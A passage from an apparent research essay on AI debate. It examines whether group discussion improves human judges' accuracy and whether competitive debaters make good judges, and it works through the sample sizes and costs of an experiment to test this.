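Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people judged a debate alone and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

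Judges on British Parliamentary panels discuss the debate to try to reach a consensus, and vote only if they can't. Barnes and McPartlon found that elite judges ended up further from their first impressions than newcomers did, but the study had no known correct answers, so we can't tell whether the elite judges were correcting mistakes or making new ones. For AI debate, it is safer to collect each judge's verdict and confidence privately and count those, even if the judges talk afterwards. The WUDC manual also warns that judges who all agree are especially likely to assume they must be right and to invent reasons afterwards.

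Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels combined different models and personas. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. These results offer a loose analogy for panels that mix debaters with other people, which the study didn't test.

The benefit of mixing debaters and outsiders on a human panel depends on which group holds the majority. Suppose every judge is right 80% of the time, but a shared convention misleads all debaters in the same 10% of debates, and their other mistakes are independent. A panel of three debaters would be right 87% of the time. Replacing one debater with an outsider whose mistakes are independent would lower this to 85%, because the two remaining debaters would still outvote the outsider whenever the convention misled them. Three judges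 from different backgrounds, all making independent mistakes, would be right 90% of the time. Developers who want to protect against debating conventions should therefore make sure that debaters never form a majority and that the other members don't share a different blind spot.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether debate experience helps, researchers would need to give the same AI debates to people with and without it. They could screen a large online pool, as Rahman and colleagues did to find people with particular beliefs about COVID-19, and match the two groups on education and reading test scores. They should record experience as a competitor separately from experience as a tournament judge. Everyone would read finished transcripts of debates between current AI systems, choose an answer, and give a probability. Liu and colleagues recommend also recording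 judges' reasons, which would show whether debaters credit unanswered claims more often.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years debating, so even a well-matched comparison can't prove that debating caused a difference in judging. But they could randomly give half the debaters and half the non-debaters two hours of training, including practice with feedback, calibration exercises and instructions to ignore tournament conventions, while the rest spent the same time on unrelated reading exercises. If training helped debaters more than others, that would suggest they had habits worth removing. If untrained debaters did as well as trained non-debaters, a developer could choose whichever group was cheaper to hire.

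The number of verdicts depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. Take 84% against 74%, the gap between debate and consultancy in New York. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

verdicts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With *p*₁ = 0.84 and *p*₂ = 0.74, this is 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.01, or 257, and a slightly more exact formula gives 260.

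That assumes the verdicts are independent, as if each came from a different person. If each judge gives *m* verdicts, researchers must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar one judge's verdicts are in accuracy. The New York results suggest a *ρ* of about 0.025 for debates. Each group would therefore need about 306 verdicts from 39 people at eight verdicts per judge, or about 384 verdicts from 20 people at 20 per judge. The debates should also cover many different questions, because a result from only four stories, as in the Brown University study, may depend more on the stories than on the judges.

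Smaller differences take many more verdicts to detect. A gap between 84% and 79% takes about 940 independent verdicts per group, and a gap between 84% and 82% takes about 5,500. Testing whether training helps debaters ten percentage points more than it helps other people takes roughly 2,100 verdicts in total, about four times as many as detecting a ten-point difference between the two groups.

However, the basic comparison would be cheap. At eight verdicts per judge and 15 to 20 minutes per verdict, the two groups together would need 150 to 200 hours of judging. Carro and colleagues paid participants an average of £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the experiment. At those rates, the judges would cost about £1,500 to £4,000.
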